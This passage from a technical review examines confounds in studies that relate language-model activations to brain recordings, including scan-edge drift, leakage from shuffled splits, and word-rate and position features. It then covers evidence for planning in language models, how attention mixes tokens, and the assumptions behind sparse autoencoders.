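On whole scans, the agent's final model looked slightly better than GPT-2 XL. Without the edges, it scored little more than half as much. The position features made predictions worse in the middle of the scan, probably because the regression had fit their weights to the drift at the edges. Removing the edges only from the test data is therefore not enough.

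Other researchers had already dealt with part of the problem. The published dataset leaves out 10 volumes at each end of every scan. According to Mehta and colleagues, Antonello and colleagues noticed in 2023 that the response in some voxels drifts during the first minute, which can inflate the scores of features with a long context by up to 20 percent. Antonello's group excluded the first 100 seconds of each test story, and some later studies did the same. But this leaves the drift at the end of the test stories and at both ends of the training stories.

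For studies sensitive to context length or story position, Mehta and colleagues recommend trimming roughly 40 volumes (80 seconds) from each end of the data in both training and testing. In a new search, they removed 30 volumes from each end in addition to the 10 already missing. The agent's score now rose gradually to 0.0851, compared with 0.0826 for GPT-2 XL. Its best model looked up words in 43 hand-written categories of meaning. Although this model's average score was similar to GPT-2 XL's, it did worse in auditory cortex and two speech regions.

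Mehta and colleagues say that earlier conclusions from this dataset still stand, because nearly all came from models that use single words or short contexts. The score for GPT-2 XL with an eleven-word context barely changed when they removed the edges, which supports their claim for that model. The risk is greater when researchers compare short contexts with long ones, because a model that receives the whole story so far can also encode how much of it has passed.

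### How shuffled splits leak information

Drift can also inflate scores, depending on how researchers split their data. A contiguous split holds out whole passages or stories for testing. A shuffled split assigns samples at random, so the second sentence of a passage may be in the test set while the first and third are in the training set. Schrimpf and colleagues used shuffled splits. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzed the three datasets Schrimpf's group had used, and the 2026 paper by Feghhi and Hadidi's group extended the reanalysis to many more models.

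The group built a model with no linguistic content, called the orthogonal autocorrelated sequences model (OASM). It gives every sample its own feature and then blurs the features within each passage, so neighboring sentences have similar features and different passages have nothing in common. For a passage of three sentences, the features might look like this:

| Sentence | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Used for |
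|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Training |
| Second | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Testing |
| Third | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Training |

Suppose the recorded responses to the first and third sentences are y₁ and y₃. Many sets of weights fit both exactly, and the smallest such set predicts ⅔(y₁ + y₃) for the second. This prediction is proportional to the average of the two neighboring responses, whatever the sentences are about. If the researcher holds out the whole passage instead, its features never occur in training, so their weights stay at zero and OASM predicts zero for every sentence in the passage.

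Averaging the neighbors works well because nearby fMRI samples are alike. Suppose neural activity at each moment is unrelated to activity at any other moment, and the blood response is the toy curve 0, 1, 2, 1. Neighboring values of the signal then have a correlation of 0.67, and the average of a value's two neighbors has a correlation of 0.87 with the value itself. Slow changes in attention, movement or the scanner can make nearby samples even more alike. If a researcher randomly holds out a fifth of the samples in a long recording, about 96 percent of the test samples will have at least one immediate neighbor in the training set.

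A language model's activations can produce the same effect. GPT-2 XL receives the earlier sentences of a passage as context, and sentences in one passage tend to share a topic, so their activations are more alike than those from different passages. The regression can use that similarity to predict slow changes in the signal that are unrelated to the text.

With shuffled splits, OASM did about as well as GPT-2 XL or better on all three datasets. It also accounted for most of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained: over 80 percent in the fMRI dataset where people read short passages, nearly 100 percent in the fMRI dataset where people listened to stories, and over 50 percent in the third dataset, where electrodes recorded the brain directly as people read single sentences. Some of this shared variance may reflect language, since neighboring sentences have related content, but a shuffled split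 cannot separate that part from slow changes in the recording.

Shuffling raised every score and also changed which layers scored best. In the dataset with short passages, the early and late layers of GPT-2 XL scored highest with shuffled splits, while the middle layers scored highest with contiguous splits. Across layers, the correlation between shuffled and contiguous scores was −0.93 in one of the dataset's two experiments and −0.76 in the other. A researcher trying to find the layer that most resembles the brain would have reached opposite conclusions depending on the split.

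The link with next-word prediction also depended on how the researchers split the data. Hadidi and colleagues retested 36 of the original models with contiguous splits and found a significant correlation only when they included static word embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every context. Among the models that take context into account, the correlation was not significant in any dataset when each model used its best method for combining activations. However, they note that other studies with longer stories and more data often find one.

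Most studies avoid this error. Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that used other datasets and found only one with shuffled splits. Contiguous splits may still leak a little if the test block immediately follows the training block, because the blood response to the last training words continues into the test block. In the two datasets where Binhuraib and colleagues compared the methods, contiguous splits gave much lower scores than shuffled ones, and removing samples near the boundaries reduced the scores further.

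### Position, word rate and untrained models

A contiguous split prevents leakage between neighbors, but some confounds recur in every passage. The clearest evidence comes from untrained models, whose weights are random. Schrimpf and colleagues found that these models predicted brain activity surprisingly well and suggested that the transformer architecture itself makes a model's computations more brain-like.

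Feghhi and colleagues found a simpler explanation in the dataset with short passages. An untrained GPT-2 XL encodes a sentence's length and its position in the passage. It encodes position because it adds a fixed vector for each token position to its input. These vectors are random before training, but sentences in the same position still receive similar ones.

The summed activations encode sentence length because of GELU, a function the model applies inside each MLP. GELU turns inputs that average zero into outputs with a positive average, about 0.28 for inputs from a standard normal distribution. Every token therefore gets a similar shift. When the researcher sums the activations over a sentence, these shifts add up, so twenty tokens produce about twice the total shift of ten.

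Hadidi and colleagues used contiguous splits and built a baseline from position and word rate (the number of words in each sample). The baseline accounted for more than 98 percent of the variance that the untrained model explained in each dataset. Adding the untrained model to this baseline did not significantly improve the prediction for any voxel, electrode or brain region. The good scores of untrained models on these datasets are therefore not evidence that the architecture is brain-like.

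Simple features also accounted for most of what the trained model explained.

| Dataset | Simple features | Share of trained GPT-2 XL's explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Short passages, fMRI | Position, word rate and static word embeddings | Over 85% |
| Single sentences, electrodes | Position | Over 80% |
| Stories, fMRI | Position and word rate | Nearly 100% |

The last row means little on its own, because GPT-2 XL explained almost none of the variance in the story dataset. In the 2024 analysis, its predictions for that dataset were no better than chance.

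The other rows do not show that the brain responds only to position and word rate, because a regression cannot determine which of two correlated features caused the variance they share. Overlapping events in a general linear model pose the same problem. In the electrode recordings, activity in many places rises over the course of a sentence, which earlier research linked to building up the sentence's meaning. A feature that counts words will predict this rise even if the brain does not count words. Hadidi and colleagues conclude that these datasets are poorly suited to finding out which linguistic features drive the predictions. They add that with so little data, overfitting may put large models at a disadvantage against simple ones.

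### Removing a suspected shortcut

Researchers can test whether a model's predictions depend on a particular feature by removing that feature from the activations and checking whether the predictions get worse. Oota, Çelik and colleagues (2023) did this in *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics* to explain why models trained only on written text can predict activity even in early auditory cortex, which processes sound.

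The researchers used scans of six people who both read and listened to the same stories. For each low-level feature, such as the number of letters in the words of each volume, they fitted a ridge regression that predicted the activations from the feature, then subtracted the prediction:

r = W − Lθ.

Here W contains the activations, L the feature, θ the fitted weights, and r what remains. If one value in an activation equals twice the letter count plus something unrelated, the subtraction leaves only the unrelated part. The researchers then used r to predict the scans, with delays of up to 12 seconds.

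Low-level text features explained all of the text models' ability to predict auditory cortex. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, describes the same result for word length. Words with more letters usually have more speech sounds, so the model's information about letters can predict a brain region that responds to sounds. Removing word length from the model's activations also removes anything correlated with it, so the removal alone cannot show which of these properties the region responds to. Toneva says her team recognized the problem only because researchers already understand auditory cortex fairly well.

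The same edit had little effect on the text models' predictions for later language regions, including parts of the temporal and frontal lobes. This is good evidence that those predictions do not depend mainly on letter or word counts. Speech models, by contrast, still predicted auditory cortex after the researchers removed low-level features, but no longer predicted the later language regions.

The edit may not remove a feature completely. It subtracts the contribution of the letters in the current volume, but an activation that includes earlier words may also contain information about the letters in the previous volume, which the regression on delayed copies could use. If so, the disappearance of predictions in auditory cortex is more convincing, but low-level features might still explain some of the predictions that survived.

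Researchers can also remove properties that they expect the brain to use. *Joint processing of linguistic properties in brains and language models* (2022) reports that removing each of several linguistic properties from the language model BERT significantly reduced its ability to predict fMRI recordings. A control analysis indicated that the drop came from the loss of linguistic information rather than from the removal method. Some predictive ability remained, so other properties must also contribute.

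### What survives other controls

*Independent-Component-Based Encoding Models of Brain Activity During Story Comprehension* (2026) controlled for word rate in a study of surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is given the words before it. Faster speech tends to contain more surprising words. After the researchers removed the part of surprisal that word rate could predict, the rest still predicted activity in the language network, and did so better than in the auditory network, a difference that word rate alone would not produce.

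Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found that the correlation between model and brain persisted with fewer dimensions and new measures of similarity. It appeared only for models trained on human language, which a general effect of having many features would not explain. But it also depended on positional encoding, which represents the order of tokens. Positional encoding could matter because interpreting a sentence requires word order, or because it helps the model predict a drifting signal.

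*From Language to Cognition* (2025) tested models of eight sizes at 34 points during training. Their ability to predict brain activity rose with their knowledge of linguistic rules, and less closely with their world knowledge and reasoning. The link with next-word prediction faded once models became better than people at using language. Position and word rate are available to a model before training, so they do not easily explain improvements that follow its knowledge of linguistic rules.

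In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) reduced models' brain alignment by training them to predict brain activity poorly while still predicting text well. For comparison, they trained other models the same way but shuffled the scans so that they no longer matched the text. On a benchmark of more than 200 datasets, the models with reduced alignment generally did worse than the comparison models, especially in syntax and semantics. The results were inconsistent for GPT-2 on one of the two fMRI datasets, where the training had less effect on alignment.

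The experiment shows that the information a model shares with the scans is useful for language tasks, but it doesn't identify that information. For example, if word length helped to predict the scans, training against brain alignment would have removed it from the activations, which might have hurt performance on some language tasks. The comparison models would have kept word length, because scans in a random order are no longer correlated with it.

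### Which errors come from the blood response

Comparing fMRI with direct recordings helps to separate errors caused by the blood response from those that any slow signal can produce.

| Error | Main cause | Role of the blood response |
|---|---|---|
| Crediting a response to the wrong words | A fixed delay or response curve that does not fit the voxel | Essential |
| Mistaking word rate for linguistic processing | More words produce more activity in each sample | Adds up the responses to nearby words |
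| Leakage from shuffled splits | Similarity between neighboring samples | Makes it worse |
| Drift at the edges of a scan | A slow change tied to scan timing | Probably minor |
| Mistaking word length for sound | A correlation in the language itself | None |

Only the first error requires a wrong HRF, and delayed copies largely prevent it. But two of the datasets that Schrimpf and colleagues used rely on a fixed assumption about the timing of the response. In the story dataset, the analysis pairs each volume with the words heard about 4 seconds earlier. In the dataset with short passages, the response to each sentence is a weight from a general linear model with the canonical HRF. If a voxel responds later than the canonical HRF predicts, part of the response to one sentence can end up in the weight for the next. GPT-2 XL's activations for the second sentence also contain information about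 the first, so they could predict the misplaced part, whereas static word embeddings for the second sentence could not. The brain region would then seem to combine the two sentences even if it processed them separately.

Word rate affects the fMRI signal even if a region responds identically to every word. Suppose each word produces the same brief burst of activity, and N(t) words occur at time t. Under the linear convolution model, the signal is proportional to Σₛ h(s)N(t − s), so it follows the word rate. An electrode recording averaged separately over each word largely avoids this, although it can still change with the word's position in the sentence.

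The blood response probably doesn't cause the drift at the edges of scans, since the response to a brief event is mostly over within half a minute. The dataset's publishers had already cut 20 seconds from each end of the scans to avoid unstable signals at the start and errors in removing slow trends. Mehta and colleagues cut another 30 volumes, or one minute, from each end.

Leakage also affects recordings that don't measure blood flow. OASM accounted for more than half of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in the electrode recordings, although shuffling distorted the fMRI results more. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026) describes related problems in MEG and in electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. A random split can put one person's recording of a sentence in the training set and another person's recording of it in the test set.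 If recordings vary in length, their length can also help identify the sentence. The researchers therefore cut every recording into 3-second windows and kept all recordings of the same stimulus on one side of the split.

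## Apparent signals of upcoming words

Electrocorticography (ECoG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on its surface. Like MEG, it tracks neural activity within milliseconds and doesn't depend on blood flow, so a wrong HRF cannot explain errors in its results. In a prominent ECoG study, the words of a story predicted listeners' brain activity before they heard each word. The researchers took this as evidence that the brain predicts upcoming words. Others later got the same result when they analyzed the sound of the speech instead of brain activity, even though the sound itself makes no predictions.

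### Brain activity before a word begins

In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) recorded brain activity from nine people with epilepsy, who already had electrodes in place for medical reasons, as they listened to a 30-minute podcast. They represented each word by its GloVe embedding, a static embedding that reflects which words tend to occur near it in a large collection of text. For each electrode, they fitted 161 regressions that predicted activity from the embeddings, each at a different time from 2 seconds before a word began to 2 seconds after.

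In the 160 electrodes that responded reliably to words, the predictions were most accurate 150 to 200 milliseconds after a word began, but they were better than chance as early as 800 milliseconds before it began. Filtering could have moved activity backward in time by at most 93 milliseconds, so it cannot explain such an early effect. The early predictions were also more accurate for predictable words than for unpredictable ones.

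Listeners can anticipate words. When Goldstein and colleagues asked people to guess each next word of the same story, the guesses were right 28 percent of the time on average. The ECoG results seemed to show that the brain also anticipates words spontaneously.

### How neighboring words can create the effect

*Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler explanation. Neighboring words are rarely independent. For example, "Holmes" often follows "Sherlock", and "goes" often follows "he". An upcoming word therefore contains information about the word the listener is hearing now, and a regression can use that information to predict the brain's response to the current word.

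Suppose a brain region responds only to the current word, and its activity has a correlation of 0.15 with some feature of that word. If the feature has a correlation of 0.4 between neighboring words, the activity will have a correlation of 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06 with the next word's feature. If each word depends only on the one before it, the correlation for the word after that will be 0.15 × 0.4² = 0.024. The correlation grows as a word approaches, as it would if the brain were gradually forming a prediction. As in the fMRI example where the analyst dropped the cue, the regression omits the real cause, here the current word, and wrongly attributes its effect to the upcoming word.

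This could also explain the advantage for predictable words, since they tend to have closer links to the words before them.

To test the explanation, Schönmann and colleagues repeated the analysis on two "passive control systems", which contain the words of a story but cannot predict them. In one, they replaced the brain activity at each moment with the embedding of the current word. In the other, they replaced it with the word's sound, measured as its loudness overall and in eight frequency bands. They used GloVe embeddings and random vectors; the random vectors identify a word but contain nothing about its meaning.

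In both control systems, upcoming words predicted the "activity" better than chance. Early predictions also appeared in two sets of MEG recordings. The advantage for predictable words appeared in the brain recordings only where it also appeared in the sound.

| Speech | Brain recordings | Advantage in the brain | Advantage in the sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherlock Holmes audiobook | MEG, 3 people | Yes | Yes |
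| Podcast | ECoG, 9 people | Yes | Yes |
| Stories in computer-generated speech | MEG, 27 people | Not reliably | No |

The three people who listened to Sherlock Holmes each heard about ten hours. The early predictions for these listeners were 17, 25 and 46 percent better when the words were predictable. The last row fits the idea that the structure of the speech causes this advantage, but it is weaker evidence because that dataset had less than a tenth as many words per person. Its sound measurements were also poorer because they included the silences between words.

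### Why the corrections fall short

Goldstein and colleagues had anticipated the problem of related neighbors. In one check, they used random vectors and removed word pairs that occurred more than once, so that the regression could not learn that "Holmes" follows "Sherlock". The upcoming words still predicted brain activity. But when Schönmann and colleagues did the same with the sound of the speech, the upcoming words predicted the sound as well. Even if every pair occurs only once, "the" will often follow short words such as "of", "in" and "at", and a regression can learn what kind of sound usually comes before "the".

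Another correction removes from each embedding whatever a linear regression can predict from the previous word's embedding. This works if the analysis predicts one embedding from another, but can fail if it predicts something else. Suppose the current word is A, B or C with equal probability, and each word's embedding is a single number.

| Current word | Its embedding | Its loudness | Next word's embedding |
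|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two embeddings are uncorrelated, so the correction changes nothing. But the next word's embedding perfectly predicts the current word's loudness, so a brain region that responded only to loudness would seem to anticipate the next word.

Schönmann and colleagues found the same problem in real speech. After the correction, embeddings no longer predicted earlier embeddings, but they still predicted earlier sounds. The advantage for predictable words also remained in both natural-speech datasets.

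Goldstein and colleagues also argued from words that GPT-2 failed to predict. After "our story begins deep in the", for example, GPT-2 predicted "ocean", but the next word was "rainforest". Before such words began, brain activity matched GPT-2's prediction, and afterward it matched the word people heard. Relationships between words in the story cannot explain this directly, because the narrator never said "ocean" at that point. But GPT-2's prediction was based on the preceding words, so it probably contains more information about them than the unexpected word does. A brain that responded only to words it had already heard could therefore produce the same pattern.

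Schönmann and colleagues propose that early activity should count as evidence of prediction only if it contains more information about the upcoming word than a passive system does. The podcast recordings fail this test, because upcoming words predicted the earlier sound better than they predicted the brain activity. But brain recordings are much noisier than measurements of sound, so a brain that does predict could easily fail it.

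Passing this test would not settle the matter either. A listener can predict the next word only from what came before, so brain activity cannot contain more information about that word than the whole story up to that point. A prediction can only make the information easier to read out. If brain activity identified the next word better than the sound of the current word did, this could reflect either prediction or memory of earlier words. In *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, a commentary on the dispute, Antonello (2026) calls for experiments that test cause and effect, because encoding models can only show correlations.

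### Comparing activity before and after a word

Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, asked whether brain activity before a word resembles the activity after it, as we might expect if the brain activates its representation of the word early. In the Sherlock Holmes and podcast recordings, upcoming words again predicted brain activity, even after the researchers removed what the words' embeddings shared with those of earlier words. But a regression fitted to the activity about 300 milliseconds after a word began could predict pre-word activity only shortly before the word. This small overlap disappeared when they removed the correlation between activity before and after the word, although a regression fitted to the pre-word activity could still predict it.

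They also added the next word's embedding to a regression that already included the current word. This improved predictions only after people had begun to hear the next word. Goldstein and colleagues had found an earlier benefit when they added the upcoming word to a regression with the previous word. But they randomly assigned words to the training and test sets, which risks the kind of leakage found in the fMRI studies.

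An fMRI study by Caucheteux and colleagues had also found that upcoming words improve predictions of brain activity. In a review *eLife* published with *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, one reviewer thought this was probably due to fMRI's low temporal resolution. The blood responses to successive words overlap, so it is hard to tell whether a response began before or after a person heard the next word. Azizpour and colleagues suggest instead that the scans may reflect expectations about general meaning.

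Another reviewer objected that a prediction need not resemble the brain's response to the actual word. The brain might represent a range of likely words, or only some aspects of their meaning. Azizpour and colleagues agreed that their comparison of early and late activity rules out only one form of prediction. They argued that their other test is more general, because adding the next word should have helped if the brain represented it in any form that a linear regression can use. A third reviewer pointed out that the researchers had given GPT-2 only 50 tokens of context and had left out words that it splits into several tokens. They said they would add these words, use longer contexts and report significance tests.

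Goldstein and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to either critique. Neither critique shows that the brain doesn't predict words. Schönmann and colleagues accept that it probably does, because people read predictable words faster and their brains respond differently to surprising ones. They object to using brain activity before a word as direct evidence of prediction.

### Reading later words from a language model

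Researchers have also found information about later words in language models. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) used a single activation from GPT-J-6B to predict what the model would write beyond the next token. At some layers, their predictions were more than 48 percent accurate.

In 2024, Wu and colleagues studied whether models compute information that is useful for later tokens but not for the next one. According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), small models showed little sign of this, while larger models allowed modest predictions of later tokens.

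These results do not show that a model plans, because it computes each activation from the text so far, which already makes some later words more likely than others. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could easily predict the later numbers, but the model needs no plan to produce them.

One way to check is to train a second probe on the input alone, which serves the same purpose as the sound of the speech in the brain studies. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) did this with an agent that had learned by trial and error. Probes trained on the agent's internal state predicted its actions up to ten steps ahead, but only slightly better than probes given only what the agent could observe. The paper still concludes that the agent plans. The agent represents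 possible paths, but a probe usually cannot predict which one the agent will take. A small advantage over input-only probes is therefore not good evidence against planning.

More flexible probes don't solve the problem. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) trained small neural networks to predict later tokens and activations in a model of an artificial language, and the results were inconclusive.

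Rhymes are a better test, because a poet often has to choose a rhyming word before writing the rest of the line. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, gave models the first line of a rhyming couplet and trained probes to predict the last word of the second line from the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The rhyming word came about eight tokens later on average. In ordinary text, probes predicted a token eight positions ahead no better than guesses based on word frequencies, but they did much better with the rhymes.

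The activation at a line break could help predict the next rhyme word even if the model hasn't planned it. If the first line ends in "fright", attention may have copied information about "fright" to the line break, and that alone would make "night" a good guess.

### Changing the supposed plan

A language model produces its own next words, whereas a listener's brain has no influence on what the narrator says next. Researchers can therefore test whether information about upcoming words in a model's activations has any effect on its output. If an activation contains a plan, changing that activation should change what the model writes.

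Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. The model must have a representation of a later word that causes it to write that word, and the same representation must influence the words leading up to that word. Suppose a model already represents "Austin" when it reads "The capital of Texas", and this representation causes it to write "Austin" after "is". This meets the first condition but probably not the second, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

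A 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic met both conditions. As Hanna and Ameisen describe it, the model completed a couplet about a man grabbing a carrot with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found a representation of "rabbit" before the model wrote the word. When they changed this representation, the model ended the line with a different word, and the words before it changed to fit.

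Hanna and Ameisen looked for a simpler kind of planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" because "accountant" comes after it. Only the largest model usually chose "an" when it was correct. To find representations of the planned words, the researchers used transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input.

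Switching these features off made the models less likely to choose "an" correctly. Where a model had wrongly chosen "a", making the features five times as strong greatly improved its choices, while strengthening random features did not. The changes had almost no effect when "a" was correct, probably because models choose "a" by default.

The "accountant" feature might have raised the probability of "an" directly, without planning. To check, the researchers changed the planning features while keeping the model's other features fixed. The effects were much weaker, so the planning features must work partly through other features. The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, but this explanation is less plausible for another task, in which models had to choose between "is" and "are" before a number.

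*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) applied the Future Lens method to the choice between "a" and "an". It found information about the following word in late layers at the point where the model predicts the article. But the test included only cases where the model's top predictions matched both the article and the following word. This made the following words unusually predictable, so the result on its own is weaker evidence of planning than the interventions.

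Longer-range planning was much rarer in Qwen-3. Hanna and Ameisen found that its models often identified the rhyme early, but even the larger ones seldom adjusted the rest of the line to prepare for it. The researchers could produce some planning in ordinary prose by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations to push a model toward a chosen word. In *What's the plan?*, Maar and colleagues (2026) used steering to change models' answers to questions, and the article before the answer changed to match in all 23 models. This shows that a model can use a plan researchers insert, but not that it would form one itself.

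Ma and Rui tested whether models use the information their probes had found at the line break. They replaced the activation there with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. This made Gemma-3-27B switch to the other rhyme in up to 63 percent of completions. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, even though probes could predict the rhyme from the same activation. Replacing the activation at the last word of the first line did change the rhyme in those two models, so they were apparently still relying on that word when they wrote the second line.

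The result for Gemma comes from only five pairs of prompts, and the rate varied from 40 to 90 percent between them. The lack of an effect in the other two models doesn't prove that they don't use the line break, because they could still access the original rhyming word directly, and that might have outweighed the replacement.

Today's best models may plan more often than these older ones, since Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with model size. But size is not the only factor, because Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than Gemma-3-27B yet showed no sign of using a plan at the line break.

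## How a language model mixes information across tokens, and what sparse autoencoders assume about it

Attention gives a language model direct access to earlier words, which is probably why replacing the activation at a line break did not change the rhyme in two of the three models. Attention also combines information from many tokens in each activation, much as each fMRI sample combines responses to several events. If attention combined tokens according to a fixed curve, researchers could undo the mixing by deconvolution, but assuming the wrong curve would cause the same errors as in fMRI.

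### Attention weights depend on the words

An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Leaving aside some rescaling, one head changes the activation xₜ at token t to

x′ₜ = xₜ + Σᵢ wₜ,ᵢ V xᵢ,

where the sum runs over the tokens up to t. The matrix V determines what kind of information the head copies, and the weight wₜ,ᵢ determines how much of it comes from token i. The weights for each t add up to 1. If they depended only on the distance t − i, the sum would be a convolution and the weights would be its response curve.

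In practice, the weights also depend on the words. A blog post, *contextual attention heads in the first layer of gpt 2*, writes the weight in that layer as

wₜ,ᵢ = pᵢfᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼfⱼ,

where pᵢ depends on the position of token i and fᵢ on its content. Both can also vary with the current token.

For example, let p be 0, 1, 2 and 1 at distances 0 to 3, the same values as in the toy blood response. If f is 1 for every word, the weights are always 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, so the head computes a convolution. Now suppose f is 3 for "river", 5 for "bank" and 1 for all other words.

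| Three preceding words | pf for each word | Weight of "river" |
|---|---|---|
| the river was | 1, 6, 1 | 0.75 |
| the river bank | 1, 6, 5 | 0.50 |

"River" is the same distance from the current token in both cases, so a convolution would give it the same weight. But it contributes a third less in the second case.

Additivity also fails. Suppose V copies a signal of 1 from "river" and 0 from every other word. The head adds 0.75 when "river" appears without "bank", and 0 when "bank" appears without "river". If these effects were additive, the two words together would give 0.75, but they give 0.50. The blood response shows a similar loss when one event closely follows another. That loss depends mainly on timing, so Wager and colleagues could correct for it using an event's position in a series. In attention, the loss depends on which other words receive attention, so a correction based on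 position alone would not work.

Researchers can, however, record every attention weight. With the weights and V, they can calculate exactly how much "river" contributed to this head's output, without deconvolution. The calculation becomes harder over many layers, because each layer mixes the outputs of the previous one and the MLPs transform them nonlinearly.

### Where a fixed curve comes close

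Some attention heads behave almost like a convolution. In six of the twelve heads in GPT-2 small's first layer, the positional part of the weight decays exponentially over about 50 tokens. Each of these heads averages over so many words that the denominator of the formula hardly changes between texts, so their combined output is roughly a decaying average of one fixed vector per word.

The blog post tested this approximation on neurons in the first MLP that respond to particular kinds of text, such as religious writing. The approximation generally predicted whether a neuron would be active, but its estimates for individual tokens were off by about 0.5. Among the other heads, three attend mostly to the previous five tokens and two attend to earlier copies of the current token. The latter two cannot have a fixed response curve, because their weights depend on where that token last appeared.

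Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, measured the average influence of a word across a whole model. They replaced one word in a 600-word text and recorded how much the activations changed at that position and every later one. In GPT-2, the average change at distance Δ, relative to the change at the word itself, closely followed

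c(Δ + 1)⁻ᵃ + (1 − c)e⁻ᵇᐩ, with ᐩ standing for Δ in the exponent.

The constants a and b set how quickly the two parts fall, and c sets the share of the first part, which has a much longer tail. In layer 6, the second part roughly halved with each additional token. The long tail mattered more in later layers.

The researchers then joined five 12-word sentences without punctuation or capital letters. In early layers, a word's average influence depended only on distance. In later layers, it also dropped when the next sentence began. Influence is therefore approximately time-invariant in early layers but not in later ones. In an untrained GPT-2, a word's influence was almost the same at every distance beyond the word itself, so the decay with distance comes from training rather than the architecture.

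A regular average can also hide large differences between individual cases. In the example above, the average weight of "river" is 0.625, which is not its actual weight in either context.

The average influence of context also has no clear end. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (Barenholtz, 2026) used language models to measure how much more earlier text helps predict a word than the same text with its words scrambled. Across ten collections of text and speech from six language families, this benefit fell roughly in proportion to 1/distance. At that rate, the words 10 to 100 positions back help about as much in total as those 100 to 1,000 positions back. A researcher studying activations has no cutoff comparable to the several minutes after which an fMRI analyst can ignore an event.

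### Layers that compute an exact convolution

Some language models use state-space layers, which carry information forward in a running state s instead of looking back at earlier tokens. In the time-invariant version,

sₜ = Asₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ and yₜ = Csₜ,

where A, B and C stay the same for every token. Substituting the first equation into itself repeatedly gives

yₜ = Σₖ CAᵏB xₜ₋ₖ.

This is an exact convolution with the response curve CAᵏB. If A is 0.5 and B and C are 1, the curve is 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. Researchers can calculate the curve from the layer's weights, so they don't need to assume its shape as they do with the HRF. The whole model is still nonlinear because it has nonlinear steps between these layers.

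In selective state-space layers, such as those in the Mamba models, these parameters depend on the input. For example, if a period sets A to 0, the state loses everything that came before it. How long a word's influence lasts then depends on the words that follow it, so the layer has no fixed response curve.

### Sparse autoencoders as an inversion

Sparse autoencoders do not trace information back to earlier tokens. They undo a different kind of mixing, that of concepts within a single activation. Summed over a text of T tokens, their training objective is

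Σₜ (‖xₜ − Dzₜ‖² + λR(zₜ)).

D contains the learned directions, the code zₜ gives their weights at token t, and R is the penalty. An SAE usually has many more directions than an activation has dimensions, so different codes could reconstruct the same activation. Using the penalty to select among them assumes that a sum of a few directions is enough to represent the activation.

Unlike deconvolution, an SAE has no blurring to undo. If it removed all the information from earlier tokens, it would remove some that the model uses.

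Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, examined what the SAE objective assumes about time. In Bayesian terms, the penalty acts as a prior, which states how likely different codes are before we see the data. Because the penalties for different tokens add up, their prior probabilities multiply:

P(z₁, …, z_T) = P(z₁) × … × P(z_T).

Under this prior, tokens are therefore independent, and the distribution of active features is the same at every position. A feature that is active on ten consecutive tokens gets the same penalty as one active on ten scattered tokens, even though a topic usually lasts for many tokens. But the prior is not a strict rule, so an SAE can still give similar codes to neighboring activations that are similar.

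### How activations depend on context

Lubana and colleagues tested these assumptions on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The similarity between an activation and those 5 to 20 tokens earlier changed with position in the text, so the activations are non-stationary, meaning their statistics vary with position. A weighted sum of the 500 preceding activations also accounted for up to 80 percent of an activation's variance.

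The 80 percent figure overstates how well context predicts the activation, because the method chooses the best weights for each token after seeing its activation. Some of the match would also occur by chance, since an activation in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 numbers and 500 random directions would capture about 22 percent of a random vector. The rest still suggests that activations depend strongly on context, but not through a fixed response curve, which would have to use the same weights for every token.

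Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, tested something closer to a fixed curve. They gave each SAE feature one weight that carried its value forward by a set number of tokens, and measured how much this reduced the SAE's reconstruction error. At a distance of one token, the error fell by 0.4 to 0.9 percent, depending on the model and SAE. At 16 tokens, it fell by about 0.02 percent in Gemma-2-2B. The small improvement doesn't contradict Lubana and colleagues, because the SAE already had access to the current activation, which contains information from earlier tokens.

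Lubana and colleagues also estimated the number of directions in which activations at the same position vary from text to text. This number grew with position, and they concluded that later activations contain more concepts, contrary to the SAE's assumption of constant sparsity. But the number could also grow because the concepts vary more between texts at later positions. If every activation contained exactly one concept, but texts used only 2 different concepts at the start and 100 later on, the measure would rise from 2 to 100, although each activation would still need only one feature.

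### Why an SAE may split a concept

If an SAE can use too few features at once, it may have to represent similar activations with different features. Lubana and colleagues call this support switching. For example, researchers have found that some language models represent the days of the week on a circle. An SAE limited to one feature per activation needs many directions around the circle because it cannot describe a point by its two coordinates. With 12 evenly spaced directions, the worst squared error is about 7 percent, and with 36, less than 1 percent. Adding features improves the fit but divides the circle into smaller pieces. An SAE that could use two features at once could rebuild every point exactly with only four directions, pointing left, right, up and down.

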